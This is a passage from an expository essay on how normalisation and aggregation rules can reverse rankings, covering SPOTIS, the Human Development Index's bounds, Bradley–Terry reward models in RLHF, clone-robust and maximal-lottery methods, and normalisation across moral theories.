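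Swing weighting avoids this because it sets the weights after the bounds are fixed. If the developer thinks one point of helpfulness is worth five points of safety, safety should get a weight of 2/3 on the 0-to-100 scale and 1/2 on the 50-to-100 scale, and B wins on both scales.

### Asking the user for the bounds

SPOTIS (Stable Preference Ordering Towards Ideal Solution) makes the bounds part of the problem that the user has to specify. Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues, in *The SPOTIS Rank Reversal Free Method for Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Support*, argue that a table of scores and weights is incomplete without them. The method has five steps:

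1. The user gives a minimum and a maximum for each objective.
2. The best bound on each objective becomes the ideal score.
3. For each option and objective, SPOTIS divides the distance from the ideal by the width of the range.
4. It takes the weighted average of these distances.
5. It ranks the options from the smallest average to the largest.

Each distance in SPOTIS is 1 minus the normalised score, so it ranks options exactly as a min-max weighted sum with fixed bounds does. The invariance proof therefore also applies to SPOTIS.

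Dezert and colleagues use SPOTIS to choose among four cars by price, fuel consumption, carbon dioxide emissions, tank size and luggage space. They rate the importance of each objective from 1 to 5 and convert the ratings into weights. Their bounds are €14,000 to €16,000 for price and 650 to 1,300 litres for luggage space. The last column of the table uses €10,000 to €20,000 and 730 to 1,130 litres instead, with the weights and other bounds unchanged.

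| Car | Price | Luggage space | Distance, original bounds | Distance, other bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Yaris | €15,000 | 737 litres | 0.478 | 0.498 |
| Volkswagen Polo | €15,350 | 952 litres | 0.556 | 0.499 |
| Suzuki Swift | €15,290 | 892 litres | 0.578 | 0.538 |
| Opel Corsa | €15,490 | 1,120 litres | 0.580 | 0.478 |

The Opel moves from last to first, although all four cars are inside both sets of bounds. Dezert and colleagues criticise TOPSIS for ranking the Opel first, which they call counter-intuitive because the Toyota is best on the three most heavily weighted objectives. But SPOTIS also ranks the Opel first once a wider price range makes each euro count for less and a narrower luggage range makes each litre count for more. The importance ratings don't specify how many euros a litre is worth, so we can't use them to decide which set of bounds is right.

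Dezert and colleagues acknowledge they know of no general principle for choosing bounds. They suggest asking experts and then testing how far the bounds can move before the ranking changes. They also say that people usually have a good idea of an objective's physical limits. This is true of a percentage, but less so of a car's price, where the relevant limit depends on what the buyer would consider.

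Users can also replace the ideal with a target inside the bounds. This keeps the ranking stable but can penalise an option for beating the target. With the paper's target price of €15,300, cutting the Suzuki's price from €15,290 to €15,000 would worsen its score.

### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has for decades publicly chosen bounds for its Human Development Index (HDI), which combines life expectancy, education and income per head. The index at first took its bounds largely from the extremes among countries, so one country's progress could lower another's score. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 1994* (1994), the 1994 index used fixed minimums and maximums instead. UNDP (2000) still used fixed values, with a lower minimum for income.

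UNDP returned to observed maximums in 2010, according to a summary posted by The English School in Cyprus. In a technical note reproduced by the tutoring company BYJU'S (2018), the maximums are the highest values observed from 1980 to 2011. UNDP (2014) then fixed the maximums again and said it hoped to keep them for at least five years. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) still used them.

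| Edition | Life expectancy, years | Income per head | Maximums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25 to 85 | $200 to $40,000 | Fixed |
| 2000 | 25 to 85 | $100 to $40,000 | Fixed |
| 2010 | 20 to 83.2 | $163 to $108,211 | Observed since 1980 |
| 2014 | 20 to 85 | $100 to $75,000 | Fixed |
| 2025 | 20 to 85 | $100 to $75,000 | Fixed |

UNDP gives a reason for each current bound. The lower bound for life expectancy is 20 years, for example, because no country in the twentieth century fell below that, and the upper bound is 85 because that is a realistic aspiration for many countries. These reasons explain where the scale starts and ends, but not why raising life expectancy from 20 to 85 years should count as much as raising income from $100 to $75,000.

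The effect of changing a bound also depends on how the index combines its parts. Since 2010 the HDI has been a geometric mean, the cube root of the product of its three scores. Raising the maximum for life expectancy from 85 to 90 would multiply the health score of every country below the old maximum by 65/70, which would lower its HDI by 2.4%. Those countries would keep their order, but one at 0.810 would fall to 0.790 and drop out of the "very high" category, which starts at 0.800. Changing a minimum can reorder countries, because it subtracts the same amount from scores of different sizes.

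The meaning of a fixed number can still change. The $75,000 maximum was in 2011 dollars in the 2014 edition and is in 2021 dollars in the 2025 edition. Prices rose between those years, so it is now a lower ceiling in real terms.

### Scores outside the range

There are three ways to handle a new option that scores beyond a fixed bound. Widening the bound changes the scale for every option, so it can reverse the order of existing options. Letting scores go below 0 or above 1 works for a weighted sum, but rules that multiply scores or take roots, like PEJWAK and the HDI, need scores that aren't negative. Clipping treats any score beyond the bound as equal to it, which preserves the order of the existing options but ignores real differences beyond the bound.

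With the same safety scale from 50 to 100 and equal weights, an answer scoring 7 for helpfulness and 0 for safety gets a total of 0.35 after clipping, and one scoring 6 for helpfulness and 45 for safety gets 0.30. The first wins because clipping treats them as equally unsafe. Without clipping, the second would win by 0.25 to −0.15. Clipping is reasonable if every score below 50 is equally unacceptable, but a developer who believes that should probably reject both answers instead of letting a point of helpfulness decide.

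UNDP deliberately ignores some differences. Income above $75,000 doesn't directly raise a country's HDI, because UNDP judges that further income adds nothing to human development as the index measures it. Nine countries, including Norway, Qatar and Singapore, were above that level in 2023. Life expectancy had also passed its maximum of 85 in Hong Kong, Monaco and San Marino, but that limit is harder to justify in the same way, since few people would say that extra years of life stop mattering at 85.

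Quark clips scores to limit outliers, but this can also weaken the penalty for rare failures. Suppose the starting model passes an all-or-nothing safety check 99% of the time. The standard deviation is 0.0995, so a pass scores 0.1 and a failure scores −9.95. Clipping the failure's score to −5 cuts the gap between them from 10.05 to 5.1. A limit of 5 has this effect on any all-or-nothing reward that the starting model earns more than 96.2% of the time. Xu and colleagues don't report how often clipping changed a score.

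### When the reference goes out of date

Frozen statistics can become outdated as training improves the model. Suppose the starting model gets 2% of answers right and uses the correct format in 50%. The frozen standard deviations are 0.14 for correctness and 0.5 for format, and dividing by them puts both rewards on the same scale at the start. Later, the model gets 50% right and uses the correct format 98% of the time. The normalised correctness scores now have a standard deviation of 3.57, and the format scores 0.28, so correctness varies almost 13 times as much.

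Whether this is a problem depends on what the developer wanted from normalisation. The fixed statistics still keep the trade-off the same throughout training, since a correct answer is worth as much as before relative to a correctly formatted one. But they no longer give each reward equal influence, and no fixed set of scales can do both once the spreads change.

Clipping makes old statistics a problem under either aim. If reward-model scores rise far enough during training, most answers may exceed the upper limit of 5 standard deviations above the starting average. Answers at 5.5 and 7 then both count as 5, so the reward no longer distinguishes between them.

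Updating the statistics restores the matching scales, but it also makes the ranking depend on the model's answers again. The order of two answers can change at an update but not between updates. Developers who want to keep the trade-off can update μ and σ, then multiply each objective's weight by its new σ divided by its old σ. This moves the clipping limits to fit the model's current scores and keeps the order of any two answers whose scores fall within both the old and new limits.

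## Reward models trained on comparisons between answers

Fixing a reward's scale determines how much each point counts, but it takes the scores as given. Many scores come from reward models trained on judgements about pairs of answers. How such a model ranks two answers can depend on which other answers the judges compared.

### From comparisons to scores

Judges usually find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each one a mark. Developers therefore show them a prompt with two answers, record which one they prefer, and fit the Bradley–Terry model, which DashArena used to rank its entrants. Each answer has a score where each entrant had an ability, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a judge prefers one answer to the other. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if one answer leads by 1, its chance is 73%. Developers train a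 neural network to produce the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, and the network can then score answers that no judge has seen. They then train a language model to write answers that score highly. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement between judges as noise around a score they all share. That assumption fails when judges apply different objectives. One may care most about helpfulness and another about safety, or developers may give them different instructions. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, for example, judges made some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that affects the judgements but isn't given to the reward model *hidden context*, such as who was judging or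 by what standard.

### A third answer changes the winner

Suppose 55% of judges prefer A to B and B to C. The other 45% apply a different objective and prefer B to C and C to A. Every judge prefers B to C, so B dominates C if each group counts as one objective.

If the judges compare only A and B, A wins 55% of the time and scores 0.20 higher than B. The table shows the results when they compare all three pairs equally often. An answer's average wins are the number of other answers it beats, averaged over the judges.

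| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average wins | Fitted score, with A at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 55% | 55% | 1.10 | 0 |
| B | 45% | | 100% | 1.45 | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | | 0.45 | −0.99 |

B now ranks first, although no judge has changed their mind about A and B. The fitted model predicts that 63% of judges prefer B to A, but only 45% do. The model gives each answer a single score, so it can't reproduce all three results. Matching B's unanimous win over C requires a large gap between their scores, while matching A's 55% win over C requires a small gap between A and C. The fitted scores are a compromise that puts B above A.

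With C in the comparisons, A needs the support of more than two thirds of the judges to rank first. With n copies of C, it needs more than (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90% for eight copies. At the original 55% support, A stays first only if judges compare A with B more than 4.5 times as often as they compare each of the other pairs. The number of comparisons for each pair therefore acts as a weight, even if developers didn't intend it.

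### Borda count by another route

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by average wins, which is the Borda count, the voting rule behind mean win rate. It does so for the same reason that DashArena's ranking matched its win totals. The order stays the same when training also penalises large scores, as it often does to keep them finite.

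The proof assumes that judges compare every pair equally often, that the data are unlimited, and that the reward model can give any answer any score. Real training meets these conditions only loosely. Language models write new answers for most comparisons, so a given answer may appear in just one. The neural network also has to give similar answers similar scores. So in practice the options are probably kinds of answer, such as cautious or detailed ones, and the Borda count depends on how common each kind was in the training data.

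After training, the reward model scores each answer separately, so adding a fifth candidate to a list of four can't reorder the original four. But adding more answers like the fifth to the training data could reorder them.

Judges can disagree without causing reversals. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that training ranks answers by their average value if judges' departures from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, and if that distribution meets a mild condition. The ranking then doesn't depend on which answers the judges compare. Reversals become possible when judges disagree more about some answers than about others, as they do about A.

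B's win is also defensible, since nobody ranks B last and 45% of judges rank A last. Those judges place C between B and A, which may mean they strongly prefer B to A, but a ranking doesn't show how far apart two options are. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of judges value the first option at 10 and the rest value it at 0. For the second option, 90% assign a value of 3 and the rest assign 1. Everyone values the third at 2. The first option has by far the highest average value, 6 against 2.8 and 2, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. Yet training on all three pairs ranks the second option first, while training only on comparisons between the first two options would rank the first one higher.

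Comparisons alone can't show which option has the higher average value. Suppose half the judges prefer an option to an alternative that all of them value at 0. The option might be worth 3 to those who prefer it and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1, or it might be worth 1 and −3, for an average of −1. The recorded choices are the same in both cases. Defending B as the better compromise therefore requires evidence about how strongly the judges feel.

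The Borda count also rewards judges who misreport their preferences. If the majority in the 55/45 example claimed to prefer C to B, A would win with an average of 1.10 wins, against 1.00 for C and 0.90 for B.

### Learning a spread of scores

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. One version learns an average μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and predicts that A beats B with probability Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version learns the probability of each of ten score levels. Developers can treat a wide spread as a sign that judges may be applying different standards.

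They tested this on HH-RLHF with reward models built on Llama 2. They measured how often each model rated a harmful answer above a safe one on 187 jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The last two rows of the table use the ten-level version.

| Training data and scoring | Preferred the harmful answer | Picked the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
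| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, spread of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, 1st percentile of the spread | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes from ranking answers by a pessimistic estimate, not from learning the spread alone. This ranking penalises answers that are helpful by one standard and harmful by another. It roughly halves the rate found with a single score, but lowers helpfulness accuracy by two percentage points.

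The experiment also made the conflict sharper than in the original data. Reward models could at first predict from the prompt which objective the judges had used, so Siththaranjan and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to relabel half the comparisons by the other objective. Developers who record the objective can avoid the problem more directly by training a separate reward model for each objective and choosing the weights themselves.

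These tests didn't add or remove answers, but the 55/45 example shows what the method could do. The version with averages and standard deviations can match all three percentages almost exactly by giving A a slightly higher average than B and a much wider spread. Ranking by average then puts A first with or without C, while ranking by the 1st percentile puts B first. The comparisons with C provide information about A here, because many combinations of gap and spread predict a 55% win, so comparisons of A and B alone couldn't establish the spreads.

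This solution doesn't extend to cycles. The same version predicts that most judges will prefer the answer with the higher average, so it can't represent a group in which most judges prefer X to Y, most prefer Y to Z and most prefer Z to X.

### Near-duplicate answers

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, use such a cycle to show that adding a duplicate answer can change which answer ranks first. In their example, X beats Y 64% of the time, Y beats Z 64% of the time, and Z beats X 55% of the time. If each answer is given half a win against itself, X has 1.59 average wins, Y has 1.50 and Z has 1.41. Adding an exact copy of Z gives Y another 0.64 wins but X only 0.45, so Y overtakes X by 2.14 to 2.04. The copied answer here was in last place, whereas Belton and Gear copied the leading option.

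Developers can merge exact copies before training. For near copies, Procaccia and colleagues propose a weighted fit:

1. Represent each answer as a point, so that similar answers are close together.
2. Define the space of all possible answers.
3. Weight each answer by the share of that space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data.
4. Multiply each comparison's contribution to the fit by the weights of its two answers.

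In their illustration, the space is a unit square with answers at three of its corners. The answer at (1, 1) has a weight of 0.375. With a near copy added at (0.9, 1), the two have a combined weight of 0.42, only slightly more than the original had alone.

They prove that for any tolerance, however small, adding an answer close enough to an existing one changes every existing score by less than that tolerance. The new answer's score is also within that tolerance of the score of the answer it resembles. The proof requires that each judge's opinion change gradually as answers change, and that the data contain the true preference percentages for every pair.

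The weighted fit stops extra copies of C from changing the ranking, because they divide C's share of the space instead of adding to it. But adding C itself can still change the ranking. In the 55/45 example, A ranks first only if C's share is below 10%, so a single C with an ordinary share would put B first.

The developer also has to choose the space and the measure of distance, much as a user of fixed scales has to choose the bounds. An unusual answer can get a large weight because no other answers in the data are near it. That weight may be right if the answer represents many that are missing from the data, but not if most of the possible answers around it are nonsense.

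In a case study, Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on one prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote answers focused on food, art or romance, and also played the judges, whose tastes formed a cycle like the one among X, Y and Z. The researchers then built a second dataset that added answers about restaurants, which were in effect near copies of the food answers. With 1,000 comparisons in each dataset, the standard fit gave romance the highest average score without the restaurant answers and art the highest with them. The weighted fit gave nearly the same scores both times, and a second definition of the space led to the same conclusion. The method therefore worked with imperfect data, but the researchers had designed the judges' tastes to produce a reversal.

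### When the model assumes independence that people lack

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) makes what sounds like the opposite criticism of reward models. Once the scores are fixed, the Bradley–Terry model and its extension to longer lists satisfy Luce's version of independence, but people's choices often violate it, as in the red and blue bus example.

Here the reward model wrongly assumes that human choices between two answers don't depend on the other options. In a rank reversal, the fitted ranking of two answers depends on a third when it arguably shouldn't. A reward model can have both problems because its formula satisfies Luce's independence condition, while the scores that training produces violate the independence condition in Arrow's theorem.

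The fault that Xu and colleagues describe appears in standard training when judges choose from more than two answers. They used the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", which GPT-3.5 answered briefly and GPT-4 answered more informatively. GPT-4 also simulated the judges, who chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. When each list had one answer from each model, the trained reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each list had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy fell below 50%. The judges still chose GPT-4 answers about 70% of the time, but they split those choices among three answers. Each got about 23%, less than the 30% for the single GPT-3.5 answer, so training gave the GPT-3.5 style the higher score.

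Xu and colleagues suggest that developers might convert each choice into several pairwise comparisons, though they warn that this may have other flaws. The conversion wouldn't help here if the chosen answer counts as beating each of the others. In 100 lists, the GPT-3.5 answer would be chosen 30 times over three GPT-4 answers, which counts as 90 wins. GPT-4 answers would beat it only 70 times. Showing judges two answers at a time solves the problem, and Xu and colleagues say the flaw is "not pronounced" in standard training on pairs.

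Some other training methods can fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning, for example, aims to make a model express each view in proportion to the share of people who prefer it. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that has ten possible phrasings, and 40% prefer one that has 100. By Xu and colleagues' formula, the trained model would express the more popular idea only 13% of the time, because each phrasing of the less popular idea adds to its total.

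### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Comparing A and B only with each other would prevent C from reversing their order, but pairwise majority can produce cycles. A *maximal lottery* handles cycles by choosing an answer at random. Its probabilities are set so that, when its answer is compared with one drawn from any other lottery, a random judge is at least as likely to prefer its answer as the other. If one answer beats every other by majority, the lottery always chooses that answer. A does so here, so the lottery chooses A with or without C.

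In the cycle among X, Y and Z, the lottery gives them probabilities of about 42.5%, 15% and 42.5%. Adding a copy of Z would split Z's probability between the two copies and leave the probabilities of X and Y unchanged. Removing Z would raise X's probability to 100%, because X beats Y. So although the lottery resists clones, its choice between X and Y still depends on whether Z is available.

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove that the ideal solution of Nash learning from human feedback is a maximal lottery, provided that judges who have no preference choose at random. Munos and colleagues proposed this training method in 2023 to find a model whose answers do at least as well as those of any rival model in head-to-head comparisons.

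They tested a related self-play method by asking Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to name a favourite colour. Of the simulated judges, 60% ranked the colours blue, red, green, and 40% ranked them red, green, blue. These rankings follow the same pattern as in the 55/45 example, and the majority is again below two thirds. Standard training made the model answer blue when the options were red and blue, but red when green was also an option. Self-play made it answer blue in both cases. When the judges' preferences formed an evenly balanced cycle, standard training made the model answer green, while self-play made it give each colour about a third of the time.

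Self-play rewards each sampled answer by its average win rate against the other samples, so the reward still depends on the rollout group. In the 55/45 example, B gets a higher reward than A while C makes up more than 10% of the samples. As training makes C rarer, A begins to get the higher reward. In theory, the group affects the path of training but not its end point.

The colour test was also easier than real training, because the method could look up what share of judges preferred one colour to another for every pair. For ordinary text, developers need a model that predicts which of any two answers judges would prefer, and its errors could bring back some dependence on the training data.

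Developers who adopt maximal lotteries also give up several things:

- **A score for each answer.** A reward model needs ten scores to rank ten answers, while comparing them all in pairs takes 45 predictions and may still produce a cycle.
- **Compromise.** The lottery always chooses A in the 55/45 example, so 45% of judges always get the answer they like least. B would spare everyone their last choice.
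- **Predictability.** When preferences form a cycle, the same question gets different answers at random. Language models often vary their answers anyway, but this may be unacceptable where users expect equal treatment.

If the judges disagree because they apply different objectives, the objective used in a majority of the comparisons also completely determines the lottery's outcome. Developers who want to trade one objective against another still have to measure them separately.

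### Evidence from systems in use

LMArena, a website where users vote between answers from two unnamed language models, ranks the models with a Bradley–Terry fit. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, explain that LMArena divides each vote's weight by how often the site shows that pair of models. Every pair then counts equally, which is the condition for the Borda result. With enough votes, LMArena's ranking should therefore approach the Borda ranking, and adding or removing one model could reverse the order of others.

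Haghtalab and colleagues studied LMArena data and found that the top of the ranking can fail to represent users with different tastes. They illustrate the problem with two populations that choose among six models. In the first, 60% of users rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in the opposite order. In the second, tastes are more mixed, but each pair of models divides users by the same percentages as in the first. Bradley–Terry ranks a, b and c highest in both cases. Those three include every user's favourite in the mixed population, but they are the three least favourite models of 40% of users in the divided one. A maximal lottery can't distinguish the two populations either, because it too uses only the percentages for each pair.

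This evidence concerns representation on a working leaderboard and doesn't measure how often a new model reverses the ranking of two others. The evidence on reward models is further from real use. The experiments by Procaccia, Xu and Maura-Rivero and their colleagues all used simulated judges and a single question or task. Procaccia and colleagues say their case study doesn't show how common clones are in practice. These results show that the comparisons developers collect can reverse a reward model's ranking, but not how often this happens in deployed systems.

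A developer could estimate that rate by removing near-duplicates, or all the answers from one source, from the training data, then retraining the reward model and counting how many pairs of unseen answers change order. Retraining on the same data with a different random seed would show how many of those changes are noise.

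## Moral theories as competing objectives

People may disagree about which of two answers is better because they hold different moral views, and one person can also be unsure which moral view is right. Philosophers treat this uncertainty as a decision problem in which the objectives are moral theories. Each theory's weight is the decision-maker's *credence* in it, or how strongly they believe it. An option's score under a theory is its *choice-worthiness*, the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. The most widely suggested rule is to choose the option with the highest credence-weighted sum of these scores.

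But the scores have no common unit. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, give the example of halving average wellbeing to quadruple the population. Under total utilitarianism it is wrong not to do this, because total wellbeing doubles, while under average utilitarianism it is wrong to do it. Neither theory determines which wrong is greater.

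When total and average utilitarianism are combined, a convenient assumption about units can settle almost every decision. If the units are set so that the two theories agree about worlds with one person, the stakes in a world of billions are far higher under total utilitarianism, and it determines nearly every decision, even at a low credence. If the units are set so that they agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism determines the decisions instead. Some philosophers concluded that people should follow the theory they find most likely, which ignores all the others. Normalisation is an attempt to take every theory into account without favouring any of them.

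### Equal ranges or equal variances

In 2000 the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best available option as equally good under every theory, and the worst as equally bad. This is min-max normalisation, which philosophers call range normalisation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer variance normalisation, which uses z-scores and so gives every theory the same variance.

Both can change the choice when someone adds an option that every theory ranks last. The payoffs below come from *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020), which adapts the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit ten people unless someone switches it to a track where it will hit one. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes. A third action, "doomsday", harms a great many people.

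| Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | −1 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 |
| Doomsday | −300 | −10 |

Suppose we have a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. The next table shows how strongly each theory supports its preferred action over the other theory's, after normalising and multiplying by credence.

| Rule | Actions available | Utilitarian lead for switching | Deontological lead for doing nothing | Choice |
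|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Two | 0.6 | 0.4 | Switch |
| Range | Three | 0.018 | 0.040 | Do nothing |
| Variance | Two | 1.2 | 0.8 | Switch |
| Variance | Three | 0.039 | 0.089 | Do nothing |

Adding doomsday increases the width of the utilitarian range from 9 to 299, a factor of about 33, but makes the deontological range only ten times as wide. Switching now requires a credence in utilitarianism of about 0.77 instead of 0.5 under either rule. The direction of the change depends on how bad doomsday is under each theory. If its deontological score were below −33.2, adding it would favour switching under range normalisation.

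### What "equal say" means

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge a normalisation by whether theories with equal credence have equal influence on decisions. They reject range normalisation because it uses only each theory's highest and lowest values. In their example, Sophie has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in an absolutist theory under which lying is simply wrong. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. If the two ranges are made equal, the lie is as bad under absolutism as forcing ten billion people into agony is under utilitarianism, so Sophie should tell the truth.

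They then give two formal arguments for equal variance. One treats a theory as a point in space, with a coordinate for each option's score. A theory that scores all n options equally has no influence on the decision, so its say can be measured by its distance from the nearest such theory. The nearest one gives every option the mean score, which makes the straight-line distance

√((x₁ − mean)² + … + (xₙ − mean)²) = √n × standard deviation.

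Equal distances therefore mean equal variances. But Manhattan distance leads instead to equalising the average distance from the median, and Chebyshev distance to range normalisation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find straight-line distance the most natural but accept that this argument alone isn't conclusive.

Their other argument uses the idea of voting power. Suppose the decision-maker becomes slightly more confident in one theory. This changes the choice between two options only if they were almost tied, and the chance of a change is proportional to the gap between the options' scores under that theory. When the choice does change, the new choice is better by that same gap under the theory. The expected improvement is therefore proportional to the gap squared, and the average squared gap over all pairs of options is twice the variance of the theory's scores. If only the chance of changing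 the decision mattered, the same reasoning would lead to equalising the average gap instead of the variance.

Variance is the only rule that both arguments support. That is a reasonable case for it if theories should have an equal say, but it isn't obvious that they should. We owe fairness to people rather than to theories, and a theory under which most decisions hardly matter arguably ought to have little influence on those decisions. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues raise this objection and say they disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare.

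### Available options or all possible options

The trolley calculation set each theory's scale using only the available actions, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call *narrow* normalisation. They prefer *broad* normalisation, which sets each scale once, from all the decisions the person might face. This is partly because narrow normalisation produces cycles. Their example uses three theories, with credences in brackets.

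| Option | Theory R (0.4) | Theory S (0.3) | Theory T (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two options are compared, every narrow method reduces to a vote weighted by credence, as with min-max. B beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, C beats B by 0.7 to 0.3, and A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4. When all three are available, C wins under both range and variance normalisation, so removing B changes the choice from C to A. If the scales in the table stay fixed, C beats B and B beats A regardless of what else is available.

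Their other reason is that some decisions matter more under one theory than under another. Whether to tell a small lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a follower of Kant. Narrow normalisation removes this difference by giving both theories the same spread in every decision.

In a related objection, Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that several approaches, including variance normalisation, can recommend a series of choices that is worse under every theory than the opposite choices. For example, suppose someone has equal credence in three theories and faces three yes-or-no decisions. Each yes gains 1 under two of the theories and loses 10 under the third, which is a different theory each time. Narrow normalisation recommends yes each time, by two theories to one, and the three choices together are 8 points worse under every theory than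 saying no each time. This can't happen with fixed scales, because each recommended choice has a weighted total at least as high as its alternative, and these totals add up across decisions.

Broad normalisation needs a way to count possible options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the probabilities a person would assign to facing each set of options before learning anything about the world. If these probabilities changed with experience, so would the trade-off between theories, and people could make choices they knew they would later regret. They admit that broad normalisation is much harder to apply, since people rarely know where an option falls among all the options they might have had. They reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct, which need not be a procedure anyone can follow.

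The prior probabilities matter a great deal, even for options that are almost never available. Suppose someone expects to face only the trolley dilemma above, with doomsday available 1% of the time. Broad variance normalisation averages the variance over the cases with and without doomsday. As a result, even when doomsday isn't available, switching requires a credence of 0.71 in utilitarianism, compared with 0.5 if doomsday were impossible. The choice therefore depends on a guess about how often doomsday might be available, rather than on whether it is available today.

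Averaging the range in the same way raises the required credence only to 0.55. The increase is smaller than with variance, which squares the large differences that doomsday creates. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues define broad range normalisation by the average range over the decisions a person might face, and hardly any of Sophie's decisions would involve ten billion lives. Her case is therefore a much weaker argument against their definition than against a range taken over every conceivable option.

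Broad normalisation also fails Arrow's version of independence, because making doomsday worse under utilitarianism could still change the choice between switching and doing nothing. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by someone who worked on these methods with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, notes that no normalisation avoids Arrow's theorem.

### Theories that only rank

Some theories only rank options, so they have no scores to normalise. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) suggest Kant's ethics as an example in *Moral Uncertainty*. On this theory, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which difference is larger. For such theories they recommend the Borda count, treating each theory as a voter and weighting its vote in proportion to the credence in it.

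In the interview *Will MacAskill on Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill says his main reason for favoring the Borda count is that it satisfies a condition he calls Updating Consistency. This condition requires that becoming more confident in a theory never makes the overall ranking worse by that theory's standard. The Borda count satisfies it because extra credence adds most to the options the theory ranks highest. He says very few other voting rules satisfy it, and those have other problems.

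The Borda count is sensitive to how finely the options are divided. Suppose a theory with a credence of 0.7 ranks A above B above C, and one with a credence of 0.3 ranks B above C above A. Under each theory, an option gets one point for every option ranked below it, and the points are weighted by the theory's credence, so A beats B by 1.4 to 1.3. If C is split into two versions that both theories rank as equal, such as doing the same thing with the left hand or the right, B beats A by 2.3 to 2.1.

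MacAskill's solution is to give each option a size, using a measure over all possible options, and to score an option by the total size of the options ranked below it instead of their number. If A, B and C each have a size of one third, splitting C into two versions gives each version a size of one sixth. A's score is 0.47 and B's is 0.43, with or without the split.

This works for exact copies, but it can fail when the theories rank one version above the other. Suppose only A and B are available, each with size 0.5, and the credences are 0.6 for a theory that prefers A and 0.4 for one that prefers B. A wins by 0.3 to 0.2. If B is then split into two halves, one slightly worse under both theories, perhaps because it takes a minute longer, the better half scores 0.45 and beats A, which still has 0.3. The better half gains its advantage by outranking the worse one, as with the slightly worse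 copies of a model on a leaderboard.

Sizes also don't help when C itself is added or removed. A needs a credence above two thirds to beat B when C is available, but only above half when it isn't. *Moral Uncertainty* lists this among the objections to the Borda count, as a violation of Contraction Consistency, the requirement that removing other options shouldn't change which one is best. Scoring every option against all possible options would fix this, but it would require the same prior probabilities as broad normalisation. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, calls the Borda count "highly and implausibly sensitive" to copies and dominated options. Nehring's repair gives the options in the comparison different weights based on the voters' preferences.

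### Relative utilitarianism

Economists face the same problem when they add up the preferences of different people. Relative utilitarianism applies range normalisation to people instead of theories and gives each person equal weight. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) prove in *Relative Utilitarianism* that it is the only rule that satisfies a set of conditions weaker than Arrow's.

Their main change is to Arrow's independence condition. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, uses an example to explain why Arrow's version is too strict. One person values three options at 1, 0 and α, and another at 0, 1 and α, where α is between 0 and 1. Arrow's condition requires the same collective ranking whatever α is, because each person's order stays the same. But it seems reasonable to rank the third option last when α is near 0, since both people value it barely more than their least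 favorite, and first when α is near 1. Relative utilitarianism ranks it first whenever α is above 0.5.

Börgers and Choo (2017) point out in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* that Arrow's condition treats every other option as irrelevant to the ranking of a pair, while Dhillon and Mertens's replacement treats only *redundant* options as irrelevant. An option is redundant if some lottery over the other options is exactly as good for everyone. Suppose one option gives two people utilities of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. A third that gives both 0.5 is redundant, because a coin toss between the first two is just as good for each of them.

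Range normalisation satisfies the condition because a redundant option's value to each person is an average of values already in the set, so it can't be anyone's new best or worst. The condition therefore protects against exact copies and compromises that add nothing new, but not against doomsday, which is worse under both theories than any lottery over the other two actions.

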